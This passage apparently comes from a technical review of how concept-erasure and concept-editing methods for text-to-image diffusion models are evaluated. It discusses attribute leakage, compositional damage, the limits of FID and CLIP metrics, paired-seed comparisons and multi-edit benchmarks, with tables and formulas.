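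The boundary between a concept and its neighbours can be unclear. EraseBench treats "polar bear" as another way of saying "bear", so an edit that erases bears should remove polar bears too, but it treats the panda as a neighbour that should survive. Zoologists classify both as bears. If an edit removed every panda and left the other three neighbours of "bear" untouched, retention would be 75%. Reclassifying the panda as a bear would raise retention to 100% without any change in the model.

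In SEE, erasing a broad class should also remove everything in it. For eight of the eleven classes, the members still appeared in most cases, with scores generally between 80% and 100% for all six methods. Saha and colleagues treat this as a way around the erasure, which is a fair reading when a model still draws cars after "vehicle" is erased. The reading fits "furniture" less well because that class includes potted plants, and someone who wanted a model to stop drawing furniture would be unlikely to object to those.

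SEE's rule can also count a picture of the erased concept as successful preservation. After an edit that erases "red car", the plain prompt "car" belongs to the preserve set. If the model generates a red car for that prompt, the picture counts as a success, even though it shows what the edit was meant to remove.

Whether a neighbouring concept should change can depend on why someone wants the edit, and a similarity score can't settle such cases. Before editing, evaluators can list which concepts must change, which must stay the same and which may do either. They can then leave the third group out of the main scores and report its results separately, so that readers who would classify the concepts differently can recalculate the scores.

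## Combined scenes and attributes

Most tests of neighbouring concepts use prompts that name one thing. When a prompt names several things, the edit must still work on the target concept, and the other things must appear as the user described them.

Arad and colleagues show an edit that met both requirements. After they used ReFACT to turn apples into avocados, the prompt "An apple and a lemon" produced an avocado and a lemon. They also used ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of weight matrix to turn the Tower of Pisa into the Eiffel Tower. After fine-tuning, "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa" produced the Eiffel Tower without a couple, and "A painting of the Tower of Pisa" produced the tower without the painting style.

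A CLIP forced choice could easily miss the absent couple. A picture of the Eiffel Tower alone is closer to "A couple in front of the Eiffel Tower" than to the same text with Pisa in its place, so it would count as a success. An evaluator has to ask about each thing in the prompt separately to detect the loss.

*Mosaic* (2026) extends the first demand to scenes with several target concepts. Each of the 28,000 prompts in its benchmark, CoME-Bench, places more than one target in the same picture. Each prompt must also include something that should be preserved, so every prompt can test both demands.

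### When the prompt contradicts the edit

A user may explicitly ask for the attribute that an edit replaced. In the gender experiments by Orgad and colleagues, prompts that named a gender mostly still produced it, with an average loss of less than six percentage points in either direction. Such edits had a much larger effect on prompts that left gender open. For example, the share of women among generated CEOs rose from 4.0% to 35.2%.

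The likely reason is the text encoder. In "a female nurse", "nurse" comes after "female", so it has a different embedding from the one the edit used. The edit therefore affects it less, and "female" also contributes its own key and value to the picture.

A prompt can also imply the attribute. After Orgad and colleagues edited "physician" towards an equal split of men and women, "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women. Here the edit did better than their upper reference for this task, an oracle that adds "male" or "female" to the prompt at random and so would have specified a pregnant male doctor half the time.

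These results cover only gender and may not carry over to colours or materials. The green-dog entry in TIMED has no prompt of this kind. Adding "a brown dog" to its negatives would show whether the edit overrides an explicit request.

### Attributes that move to another object

The SEE benchmark tests attribute leakage with prompts that pair the target with an object to be kept, such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant" after an edit that erases couches. The judge looks for a blue couch, which should be gone, and for a blue potted plant, which nobody asked for. Saha and colleagues used the same seeds for the original and edited models and obtained these percentages with CLIP as the judge:

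| Model | Target with the attribute | Kept object with the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 31.6 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 24.4 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 29.3 | 58.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 27.5 | 60.0 |
| ESD | 32.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 33.0 | 61.1 |

The original model already gave the attribute to the wrong object in 35% of images, so the edits added between 17 and 26 percentage points. CLIP is weak at identifying which object has an attribute, but three question-answering models gave scores within 1.5 points of CLIP's in this column.

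SPM removed the fewest targets and leaked the most, while RECE removed the most targets and had the second-lowest leakage. These results do not support Saha and colleagues' description of leakage as a trade-off for effective erasure.

They also report that size leaks more than colour or material. That is true of the raw percentages, but the unedited model already gave the kept object the target's size in 55.3% of images, its colour in 20.4% and its material in 30.2%. Measured as an increase over those figures, in percentage points, size never leaks the most:

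| Model | Colour | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | +29.7 | +9.6 | +11.2 |
| RECE | +25.1 | +20.0 | +20.7 |
| MACE | +29.3 | +25.7 | +16.0 |
| SPM | +29.5 | +30.1 | +17.9 |

Colour scores rose by 25 to 30 points and size scores by only 11 to 21. Size is also hard to judge from a picture, because a donut that fills the frame looks large regardless of the size given in the prompt.

The missing object may explain some of the leakage, since "blue" can apply only to the plant once the couch is gone, but an example with "large" shows that it cannot explain all of it. After RECE erased "couch", CLIP still detected a large couch in 58.4% of images for a prompt about a large couch and a donut, and a large donut in 79.3%. These rates add up to 137.7%, so at least 37.7% of the images must have shown both. In the unedited model, at most 32.0% showed both, because only 32.0% showed a large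 donut. If CLIP's detections are correct, leakage increased even in images that still contained the couch.

Methods that edit the prompt's embedding instead of the weights can leak even more. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested Semantic Surgery, the method that did so well on paraphrases of objects, on SEE. Its leakage to kept objects was about 1.4 times that of the weight-editing methods, and the target with its attribute survived more than twice as often. Semantic Surgery subtracts one direction from the embedding of the whole prompt, so it has no way to determine whether "yellow" belongs to the car or the tree.

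Dai and colleagues identify the words that refer to the target, partly by looking them up in WordNet, a database of word relations. They then encode the prompt again with those words blanked out and use the result as a guide during the first 60% of the denoising steps, when the model assigns attributes to objects. They report that this roughly halves the leakage.

### What attention maps add

For each word in the prompt, an attention map shows which parts of the image attend to it. Saha and colleagues compared these maps before and after erasure. In one example, the map for "wooden" highlighted a bench in the original model and a bird in the edited one, which generated a wooden bird. In another, the highlighted area for "large" moved from a couch to a donut, although the couch was still there.

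They also measured how widely the attention for the target's name was spread across the image. Methods that often failed to remove the target had more scattered attention, and RECE had both a low failure rate and concentrated attention. This is the reverse of an unedited model, where attention is concentrated when the object appears in the picture and scattered when it is missing.

The maps fit the idea that erasure redirects attributes, but they don't establish that the shift in attention causes the leakage. The comparison of spread covers only a few methods, which differ in many other ways. *CoBind* (2026) points out that a strong response to a word does not ensure that its attribute goes to the right object. A more direct test would copy the original model's attention map for "wooden" into the edited model. If the bird then had feathers again, the shift would be a cause of the leakage.

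### Scenes that have nothing to do with the target

An edit can also damage composition in prompts that never mention its target. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Erasure or Erosion?* on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited with 17 methods to remove nudity. They used two benchmarks and left out any prompt that mentioned nudity.

T2I-CompBench++ scores eight abilities from 0 to 1. Three concern binding, which means giving each object its own colour, shape or texture, as in "a green banana and a brown dog". Two concern position, in the picture plane (2D) and in depth (3D). The others are counting (numeracy), relations such as "holding", and complex prompts that combine several demands. GenEval, the detector-based benchmark, reports the share of images that satisfy prompts about one object, two objects, colours, positions or counts.

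In the table, the first column gives the percentage of 200 prompts associated with nudity on which erasure succeeded. The next three columns are from T2I-CompBench++ and the last three from GenEval:

| Model | Nudity removed | Colour binding | 2D position | Numeracy | Two objects | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0 | 0.357 | 0.117 | 0.449 | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.281 |
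| SPM | 59.0 | 0.345 | 0.125 | 0.448 | 0.323 | 0.035 | 0.309 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.351 | 0.080 | 0.455 | 0.343 | 0.028 | 0.291 |
| UCE | 93.5 | 0.351 | 0.092 | 0.430 | 0.268 | 0.020 | 0.288 |
| RECELER | 95.0 | 0.289 | 0.090 | 0.433 | 0.258 | 0.020 | 0.269 |
| ESD | 93.0 | 0.260 | 0.086 | 0.405 | 0.240 | 0.023 | 0.209 |
| MACE | 89.5 | 0.263 | 0.056 | 0.358 | 0.242 | 0.010 | 0.231 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100.0 | 0.171 | 0.052 | 0.225 | 0.199 | 0.020 | 0.259 |
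| SalUn | 100.0 | 0.121 | 0.028 | 0.220 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.097 |
| EraseDiff | 100.0 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

Averaged over all 17 methods, the score for 2D position fell by 41%, colour binding by 29%, texture binding by 26% and numeracy by 23%. Three methods that severely damaged the model (SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands) account for much of this decline. SalUn and Scissorhands often drew repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, and EraseDiff put a generic figure in the centre regardless of the prompt. Without these three, the average score fell by about 26% for 2D position, 15% for colour binding and 9% for numeracy.

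The GenEval results show most clearly why combined scenes need their own test. The nine other methods with GenEval scores average 92.5% accuracy on single objects, the same as the unedited model. On two objects they average 26.8%, down from the unedited model's 35.1%, and a retention test that prompts for one object at a time would have missed this drop.

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe the damage that erasure does to composition as "neither uniform nor inevitable", which summarizes their numbers better than their conclusion that stronger erasure comes with worse composition. The most destructive methods fit that conclusion, but ACE does not. It removed nudity in 99.5% of cases, and its average on each benchmark was no lower than the unedited model's, although its score for 2D position fell by 31%. MACE removed less nudity than ACE and did worse on every measure of composition in the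 table.

Some of the percentage changes reflect a difference of very few images. GenEval's position scores are consistent with 13 successes in 400 images for the unedited model, 8 for UCE and 14 for SPM. UCE's reported fall of 38.5% would then be a difference of five images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could hardly place objects correctly even before editing, so this category is a poor measure of how an edit affects that ability.

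The shape binding results are also odd, because 11 of the 17 methods improved the score, RECE by as much as 18.5%. Komaei Koma and colleagues take this as a sign that coarse shapes are robust. But removing nudity should not make a model better at shapes. All the methods are compared with the same unedited images, so if those happened to score low, every method would look better than it is.

They also found that relations such as "holding" were the most stable category, with an average fall of only 6.6%. Almost every method scores around 0.3 here, which looks like a plain CLIP cosine. CLIP scores even wrong captions well above zero, so percentage falls in this category will be small whatever happens to the pictures. For example, EraseDiff kept 64% of the original score here, even though it scored zero on 2D position.

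The two benchmarks can give different results for the same ability. AdvUnlearn lost half of its numeracy score on T2I-CompBench++ but only 8% of its counting score on GenEval. Komaei Koma and colleagues noticed that this model often ignored the first object in prompts with several, so the results may depend on how many objects the counting prompts contain. FID, which measures general image quality, did not reveal the problem, as it rose only from 17.87 before the edit to 18.48 after it.

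All these figures come from erasing one broad concept that is closely tied to images of people. An edit to roses or to one artist's style might do less harm to unrelated scenes, or harm different ones.

### Things that usually appear with the target

Some concepts appear with the target so often that an erasure method may remove them too. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts what appears in pictures of a target into the target itself, harmful concepts that should also be removed, and harmless ones that should be kept. It calls the harmless ones CARE and gives as examples people for nudity, stars for Van Gogh and fresh water for the tench.

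Their CARE score tests one such concept per target. The edited model draws images from prompts such as "a calm depiction of stars", and CLIP compares each image with the word "stars" and 80 object names from MS-COCO. With $w^*$ for the concept to be kept, $O$ for the other names and $x_1,\dots,x_S$ for the images,

$$\text{CARE score} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{CLIP}(x_s,w^*)=\max_{w\in\{w^*\}\cup O}\mathrm{CLIP}(x_s,w)\Big].$$

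The score is the share of images for which the right word comes first. The main results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were as follows, with dashes where the main comparison gives no score:

| Model | Person, after erasing nudity | Stars, after erasing Van Gogh | Fresh water, after erasing tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| UCE | 0.83 | 0.84 | – |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.05 | – |
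| AGE | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

MACE preserved people almost perfectly but nearly lost the ability to draw stars. Its FID after erasing Van Gogh was 12.60, better than the unedited model's 14.12, so the usual quality measure improved when it should have worsened. AGE's high score for fresh water is less meaningful than it seems, because the tench was still recognizable in 64% of its images.

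ReCARE is Kim and colleagues' own method. It collects words that CLIP associates with pictures of the target, discards those closest to the target and those furthest from it, and trains the model to preserve the rest. Published examples of the preserved words include "person" for nudity and "stars" for Van Gogh, both of which the score tests. The high scores therefore show that ReCARE can preserve concepts it was trained to preserve. A fairer test would use co-occurring concepts that are not on its list.

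Results depend heavily on which words are protected. When Kim and colleagues had STEREO protect the word "person" while erasing nudity, a detector found people in 64% of images for the prompt "A person". Protecting "figure" instead raised the rate to 92%.

The evidence for the score is mixed. It correlates strongly with people's counts of images that contain the concept ($r = 0.905$). But when Kim and colleagues repeated the nudity test with SigLIP as the judge instead of CLIP, AdvUnlearn went from the second-lowest score (0.36) to the highest (0.80). Unless that is a misprint, the ranking of the methods depends on the judge, although the paper states that the order stayed the same.

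Each prompt for the CARE score also names the kept concept alone. The score can show that the model no longer draws stars, but not whether it still draws them for "a starry night in the style of Van Gogh", where they are most likely to disappear. That prompt would have to be tested separately.

### Separating new damage from old errors

*CoBind* notes that current image generators still make systematic errors when a prompt combines objects, attributes and relations. An evaluator therefore has to find out which errors the edit introduced. The usual way is to run both models on the same prompts with the same starting noise. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* defines the effect on retained concepts this way, as the average difference between the two models' images for the same input:

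$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(G_{\text{edited}}(z,q),\,G_{\text{original}}(z,q)\big)\big],$$

where $z$ is the noise, $q$ the prompt and $d$ a measure of difference. In its experiments, however, it computes scores for each model and compares those, and a comparison of averages loses much of the information in the pairs.

UCE's result on two objects shows how much. The success rate fell from 35.1% to 26.8%. Perhaps the edit broke 8.3% of the images and repaired none, in which case about a quarter of the scenes that the original model got right are now wrong. The same averages would result if the edit broke every one of those scenes and repaired 26.8% of the images elsewhere. To tell these cases apart, let $o_i$ and $e_i$ be 1 if the original and edited images for pair $i$ are correct and 0 if not. Over $n$ pairs,

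$$\text{broken} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i o_i(1-e_i), \qquad \text{repaired} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-o_i)\,e_i,$$

and the fall in the average is the first minus the second.

An edited model can fail by chance on images that the original got right, because a small change in the weights can rearrange a picture much as a new seed would. If the model succeeded 35% of the time on every prompt and the edit only reshuffled the pictures, $0.35 \times 0.65$, or 23% of all image pairs, would go from right to wrong, and another 23% from wrong to right. Running the original model with a second set of seeds estimates the actual rate of such changes. With several seeds per prompt, an evaluator can also compare the two models' success rates on each prompt and find scenes that the original model usually gets right and the edited one usually doesn't.

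When a prompt contains the edit's target, the original model's image for the same prompt is the wrong reference for part of the picture. If an edit changes apples to avocados, the edited model's images for "an apple and a lemon" should be compared with the original model's images for "an avocado and a lemon", which are the oracle for that scene. If the original model also often leaves out the lemon, the edit did not cause the omission. If an edit erases couches, the reference prompt for "a blue couch and a potted plant" can leave out the couch or replace it with something neutral, as in "a blue object and a potted plant". If the original model also draws a blue plant for that prompt, the color leaks because "blue" no longer describes a specific object, and this would happen with any method that removes the couch.

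## Image quality, unrelated prompts and many edits at once

Editing papers usually also check how an edit affects the model's other images by measuring FID and the average CLIP score on images generated from thousands of MS-COCO captions. If both stay close to the unedited model's scores, the papers usually conclude that the edit has preserved general quality.

### Why everyday captions miss local damage

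When Orgad and colleagues tested TIME, specificity fell by 22 points but FID improved from 12.67 to 12.10. The scores from Arad and colleagues show a similar mismatch:

| Dataset | Model | Specificity | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED | Unedited | 95.68 | 12.67 | 26.50 |
| TIMED | TIME | 75.95 | 12.10 | 26.12 |
| TIMED | ReFACT | 79.18 | 12.48 | 26.44 |
| RoAD | Unedited | 99.36 | 12.67 | 26.50 |
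| RoAD | TIME | 75.36 | 17.56 | 26.42 |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 95.44 | 12.47 | 26.48 |

ReFACT lost 16.5 points of specificity on TIMED and 3.9 on RoAD, yet its FID was almost identical on the two datasets. TIME lost 19.7 points on TIMED and 24.0 on RoAD, but its FID rose only on RoAD, where some of its images were incoherent. FID therefore reflected incoherent images but hardly any of the loss of specificity.

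One reason is that few everyday captions mention anything close to the target. Suppose an edit changes a share $q$ of the images and moves their feature vectors by $\delta$ on average. The mean of the generated set moves from $m$ to $m+q\delta$, and the first term of FID changes by

$$2q\,\delta\cdot(m-m_w) + q^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2,$$

where $m_w$ is the mean for real photographs. If the edit affects 1% of the images, the last part is only a ten-thousandth of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The first part is negative when the change happens to move the images towards the photographs, so a side effect can even improve FID. An evaluator who wants to know how far the edited model has moved could use the original model's images as the reference set instead of photographs.

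Orgad and colleagues also pooled images from many models. They applied each of the 104 edits to a clean model and generated images for 289 captions with each edited model (233 with one of them), for 30,000 images in total. This covers every edit, but if one edit had made its model produce only noise, less than 1% of the pooled images would have been affected. A separate average CLIP score for each edited model would reveal such a failure.

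### FID on an erasure test's own prompts

Wei and colleagues computed FID differently in *EMMA*. They compared 40,504 MS-COCO photographs with images from their own erasure and retention prompts, so the generated set includes the model's attempts to draw the erased concept. The table shows the results for ESD next to its retention of similar concepts:

| Domain | FID, unedited | FID, ESD | Retention, unedited | Retention, ESD |
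|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 42.85 | 34.81 | 94.5 | 74.6 |
| Celebrities | 130.03 | 84.20 | 82.2 | 68.6 |
| Artists' styles | 111.10 | 86.44 | 68.7 | 20.0 |
| Logos | 97.00 | 75.87 | 39.2 | 27.1 |
| Harmful content | 76.95 | 69.66 | 63.1 | 48.0 |

Wei and colleagues applied four methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID improved in every domain, while retention of similar concepts fell. ESD retained the fewest similar concepts in all five domains but had the best or second-best FID in each.

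A likely explanation is that FID compares the generated images with reference photographs. *EMMA*'s prompts for styles begin "a photo in the style of", and a model that has lost the style may draw something closer to an ordinary photograph. The same may happen when a prompt for a celebrity no longer produces a publicity portrait. In these domains, the erasure itself and the damage to other styles and faces can improve FID. Wei and colleagues interpret the scores as evidence that most methods preserve image quality, but the scores cannot establish this.

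*EMMA*'s FID values also can't be compared with those for TIME. The same unedited model scores 42.85 on *EMMA*'s object prompts and 12.67 on everyday captions, a gap far larger than the effect of most edits.

### Other faults of FID, and CMMD

FID depends on features from Inception-v3, a network trained on natural images. According to *TRIG* (2026), Parmar, Zhang and Zhu showed in 2022 that careless resizing and compression change these features and therefore the score. A fair comparison between an edited and an unedited model requires identical image processing for both.

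FID also uses only the mean and covariance of the features, which fully describe their distribution only if it is Gaussian. For example, a single feature that is always either −1 or 1, equally often, has the same mean and variance as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The FID between them would be zero, although the two distributions are very different.

A third fault is bias in small samples. If $\hat m$ is the mean of $N$ generated images, then on average

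$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat m-m_w\rVert^2 = \lVert m-m_w\rVert^2+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(C)}{N},$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the generated features. The extra term makes FID too high when $N$ is small. It also grows with the variety of a model's images, so two models can have different biases at the same sample size. *TRIG* credits Chong and Forsyth (2020) with showing that the bias depends on the model and with deriving a corrected version. *Neural Approximate Mirror Maps for Constrained Diffusion Models* (2024) follows the common practice of using 50,000 generated and 50,000 real images.

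*EMMA* may have computed FID from far fewer images. It reports results averaged over target concepts, and each object has 51 prompts with 30 images each. If Wei and colleagues computed FID separately for each target, each object's FID comes from 1,530 images. That would be too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for the usual Inception features, which have 2,048 dimensions.

CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces both parts of FID. It takes features from CLIP and compares the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

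$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are features of two images from one set, $y$ and $y'$ come from the other, and $k$ is a function that is large when two feature vectors are close. With a suitable $k$, the result is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so CMMD needs no Gaussian assumption. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), a paper on faster image generation, reports CMMD alongside FID.

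The theoretical case for CMMD is good, but it addresses only some of the problems with testing edits. CLIP captures some things poorly, including which object has which attribute. Rare damage also remains hard to detect. If an edit changes a share $q$ of the images, the squared MMD between the original and edited sets is $q^2$ times the value for the changed images alone. When $q$ is 1%, it is again 10,000 times smaller.

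*CADMA* (2026) also objects that both measures give a single number, which cannot show whether a model draws worse pictures or less varied ones. An edit that turned every wild cat into a house cat would reduce variety without making any picture look worse. Some researchers therefore report separate scores for quality and variety, such as precision and recall.

### Comparing pictures from the same seed

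Evaluators can also use the paired comparison described for combined scenes to detect changes in unrelated pictures, by measuring how different the two pictures in each pair look. A common measure is LPIPS, which runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the activations position by position at several layers. It is tuned to agree with people's judgments of similarity, and a lower score means the pictures look more alike.

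In *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) used LPIPS to check whether erasing some artists' styles changed the styles of others. They generated images from 2,500 prompts for 500 artists whose styles should have stayed the same, and also computed the images' CLIP scores.

The paired test gives one score per prompt and seed, so the evaluator can sort the scores and inspect the worst cases. If an edit changes one picture in a hundred, the average LPIPS may still be low, but the changed pictures will be near the top of the list. They will stand out less if the edit also slightly rearranges all the others, as a closed-form edit can.

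LPIPS measures how much a picture has changed, not whether the change is harmful. A lynx that now faces left may be as far from the original in LPIPS as a lynx that has become a house cat. A judge still has to check whether the requested animal is there, though the LPIPS scores can help decide which pictures people should look at first. Here too, pairs of pictures from the original model with two different seeds give a useful scale for the scores.

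### How side effects add up

Someone who maintains a model may want to make hundreds of edits to it. Suppose the source embeddings $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are at right angles to one another, and let $r_i$ be the change in output that edit $i$ requests. A joint closed-form edit then shifts the output for another word, with embedding $n$, by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i\cdot n}{\lambda+\lVert c_i\rVert^2}\,r_i.$$

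Each term may be too small to notice, but the terms add up. The sum of 100 terms of similar length is about 10 times as long as one term if their directions are unrelated, and about 100 times as long if they all point the same way. Erasing many artists by turning each into "art" could come closer to 100 times, because all the edits have the same target.

Orgad and colleagues combined 82 TIMED edits in one model, with $\lambda$ raised from 0.1 to 1,000. Efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, both slightly higher than for single edits. But the combined edits affected neighbouring concepts much more, with specificity at 47%, compared with 68% for single edits and 90% for the unedited model.

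Even 47% may understate the damage, because the forced choice for each edit tests only for that edit's own attribute and can miss an attribute introduced by another of the 82 edits. The figure could also overstate the damage if a prompt that should stay unchanged after one edit is the source prompt of another. Before testing a joint edit, the evaluator should check the prompt lists against each other.

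Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to apply 90 edits in sequence, alternating between TIMED and RoAD. They repeated this in three orders and measured efficacy, generality and specificity after every ten edits. All three fell only slightly. In their examples, the edits to the British monarch and to daffodils lasted, but an edit that turned carnations into foxgloves had failed after 20 edits. Losing one edit out of 90 lowers efficacy by only about a percentage point, so studies of sequential edits should also report success by how long ago each edit was made.

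Basu and colleagues (2023) used Diff-QuickFix to remove ten concepts at once: five artists' styles and five objects, including Snoopy, R2-D2 and cats. The CLIP scores for the removed concepts were similar to those after single edits. They then removed 50 artists' styles together, and the average CLIP score with the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. A ruined model could also score 0.21, and they reported neither FID nor scores on unrelated prompts for these joint edits. They tested single edits for side effects by removing one of the ten concepts and scoring the other nine. They found almost no change, but most of those pairs, such as Van Gogh and R2-D2, are not closely related.

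### A benchmark with hundreds of edits

Xiong and colleagues built the ImageNet Concept Editing Benchmark (ICEB) to test up to 300 edits in one model. Each edit turns one ImageNet class into another, chosen at random from the five most similar classes available. They had ChatGPT write the test prompts and kept those where an image classifier gave the right class a probability above 0.5 on the unedited model's images.

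They use the classifier's confidence instead of a forced choice. Let $p_M(h,h)$ be its average confidence that model $M$'s images for class $h$ show that class. For $H$ classes that no edit should affect, the side effect is

$$\text{Holdout Delta}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\big[p_{\text{edited}}(h_i,h_i)-p_{\text{original}}(h_i,h_i)\big].$$

A value of zero means no average change, and a negative value means damage. A similar score, Source2Dest, measures how much confidence in the desired class rises after the edit.

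The comparison covered eight earlier methods. After 30 edits, only models edited with ESD-x, ReFACT or the researchers' own method, EMCID, still generated the other classes well, but the ESD-x and ReFACT edits no longer worked well. Arad and colleagues reported a much better result for ReFACT after 90 edits, but the two tests use different edits, and ICEB's criterion is stricter than a forced choice. Gu and colleagues also found lower scores for ReFACT with a threshold stricter than a forced choice.

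EMCID edits several layers of the text encoder. For each layer, it computes

$$W^*=W_0+\alpha\,(V_1-W_0K_1)K_1^\top\big[(1-\alpha)K_0K_0^\top+\alpha K_1K_1^\top\big]^{-1},$$

where $W_0$ is the old matrix, $K_1$ holds the inputs to change, $V_1$ the desired outputs and $\alpha$ the strength of the edit. $K_0$ stands for inputs from a large collection of ordinary captions. TIME has $\lambda I$ in the corresponding place, which penalizes changes equally in every direction. The term $K_0K_0^\top$ penalizes changes most in the directions that ordinary captions use, so the edit relies more on directions they rarely use.

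In a second task, Xiong and colleagues corrected 140 names that Stable Diffusion 1.4 rendered incorrectly, such as "snowbird", another name for the junco. They also gave UCE a list of 200 classes to preserve.

| Model | Source2Dest, simple prompts | Source2Dest, varied prompts | Holdout Delta | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | – | 26.62 | 13.93 |
| EMCID | 0.569 | 0.345 | −0.145 | 26.24 | 15.00 |
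| UCE | −0.031 | −0.076 | −0.746 | 12.71 | 138.42 |

The two usual quality scores, FID and CLIP score, clearly show that UCE ruined the model. They suggest that EMCID did almost no harm, but it lowered the classifier's confidence on other classes by 0.145. UCE lowered that confidence by 0.746, so the original confidence must have been at least 0.746. EMCID therefore reduced it by between 14% and 20%.

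Artists' styles were easier to remove in large numbers. EMCID erased up to 1,000 of them with little change in FID or CLIP score on everyday captions. When fewer than 100 styles were removed, it preserved the styles of the 500 other artists only slightly better than UCE did. Beyond 500 removals it did much better, and by then UCE had ruined the model. A test with ten edits would therefore have shown little difference between the two methods.

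### Changes in who appears in the picture

An edit can also change the apparent gender or ethnicity of people in images generated from unrelated prompts. Wei and colleagues tested this in *EMMA* with everyday scenes, such as "A person walking down a street while holding an umbrella". They generated ten images for each prompt, then replaced "person" with "woman" and "man". A separate set of prompts specified a White, Black or Asian person.

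Their score compares the neutral images with those that specify a group. With $I_n$ for a neutral image, $I_{\text{ref}}$ for the matching image of a man or a White person, and $I_a$ for that of a woman or a Black or Asian person, it is

$$B_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\mathrm{sim}(I_n^{(i)},I_{\text{ref}}^{(i)})-\mathrm{sim}(I_n^{(i)},I_a^{(i)})\big].$$

A positive score means that neutral images are more similar to those of men or White people. Wei and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP and with SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in matching parts of two images. They say that ESD consistently amplified both gender and ethnic bias, but their scores support only part of this:

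| Model | Gender, CLIP | Gender, SSIM | Black, CLIP | Asian, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| ESD, objects | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| ESD, celebrities | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| ESD, artists' styles | 0.011 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| ESD, harmful content | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| ESD, logos | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.021 |

With CLIP, gender bias rose in all five domains, but neither measure of ethnic bias rose in any of them. With SSIM, gender bias fell slightly in four domains and rose by 0.001 in the fifth.

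The differences are also small, and the paper gives no error bars. The gender test has 15 sets of prompts, so the unedited score comes from 150 comparisons. If single comparisons varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, that score would have a standard error of about 0.004, while the reported increases are 0.002 to 0.009. All five domains are compared with the same unedited score, so if it were low by chance, every domain would appear to increase.

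More fundamentally, image similarity depends on much more than who is in the picture. Clothing, pose and background can all make a neutral image look more like the image of a man. A score near zero can also be misleading. If an edited model's output no longer depended on the words "man" and "woman", it would produce nearly the same picture for all three prompts and get such a score, even if everyone in its pictures looked male. Wei and colleagues tried a third similarity measure, DreamSim, but dropped it because its results often conflicted with their visual judgments.

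A direct count would be easier to interpret. Annotators could record the apparent gender or ethnicity of each person in images generated from neutral prompts with the same seeds before and after the edit, without knowing which model made each image. Detecting small shifts would require many images, since a share near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points with 150 images and 1.6 points with 1,000. The prompts should also include roles related to the edit. For example, erasing a famous singer might change who appears for "a singer on stage", and scenes with umbrellas and kites would not show that change.

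## Whether editing the located site is better than editing elsewhere

An edit may have few side effects because it changes the right place, or because it changes so little that it would do little harm anywhere. The edited model's scores alone can't show which explanation is correct. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit doesn't show whether the same change would have worked elsewhere, or worked better. It also doesn't show whether edits succeed more often where the localization result is stronger. Answering these questions requires editing sites that the search did not pick, yet researchers who localize concepts often present a successful edit as confirmation that they found the right site.

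### Two results for the same text encoder

In 2023, Basu and colleagues compared editing the layer they had located, the first self-attention layer (layer 0) of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, with editing self-attention layers 1 to 11. They applied Diff-QuickFix to each layer separately and averaged the results over objects, styles and facts. Editing layer 0 lowered the CLIP score with the original concept. Editing any of the other eleven layers left the score high, and the sample images looked much as they had before the edit.

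The control is good in that it kept the formula and the type of matrix the same, but the strength of the edit may have differed between layers. For a single source token whose input to the matrix is $k$, the closed-form edit makes a fraction $\lVert k\rVert^2/(\lambda+\lVert k\rVert^2)$ of the requested change. If Basu and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ throughout, layers whose inputs had smaller norms received weaker edits.

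Arad and colleagues nevertheless edited layers 7 and 9 of the same kind of encoder with success, and their tuning results suggest that almost any layer would have served. These are ReFACT's scores, in per cent, on the short tuning lists:

| Edited layer | TIMED efficacy | TIMED generality | TIMED specificity | RoAD generality | RoAD specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5 | 68.3 | 88.4 | 85.8 | 93.5 |
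| 1 | 91.0 | 71.8 | 80.7 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 92.0 | 75.5 | 87.0 | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| 3 | 95.5 | 73.0 | 85.3 | 88.2 | 93.1 |
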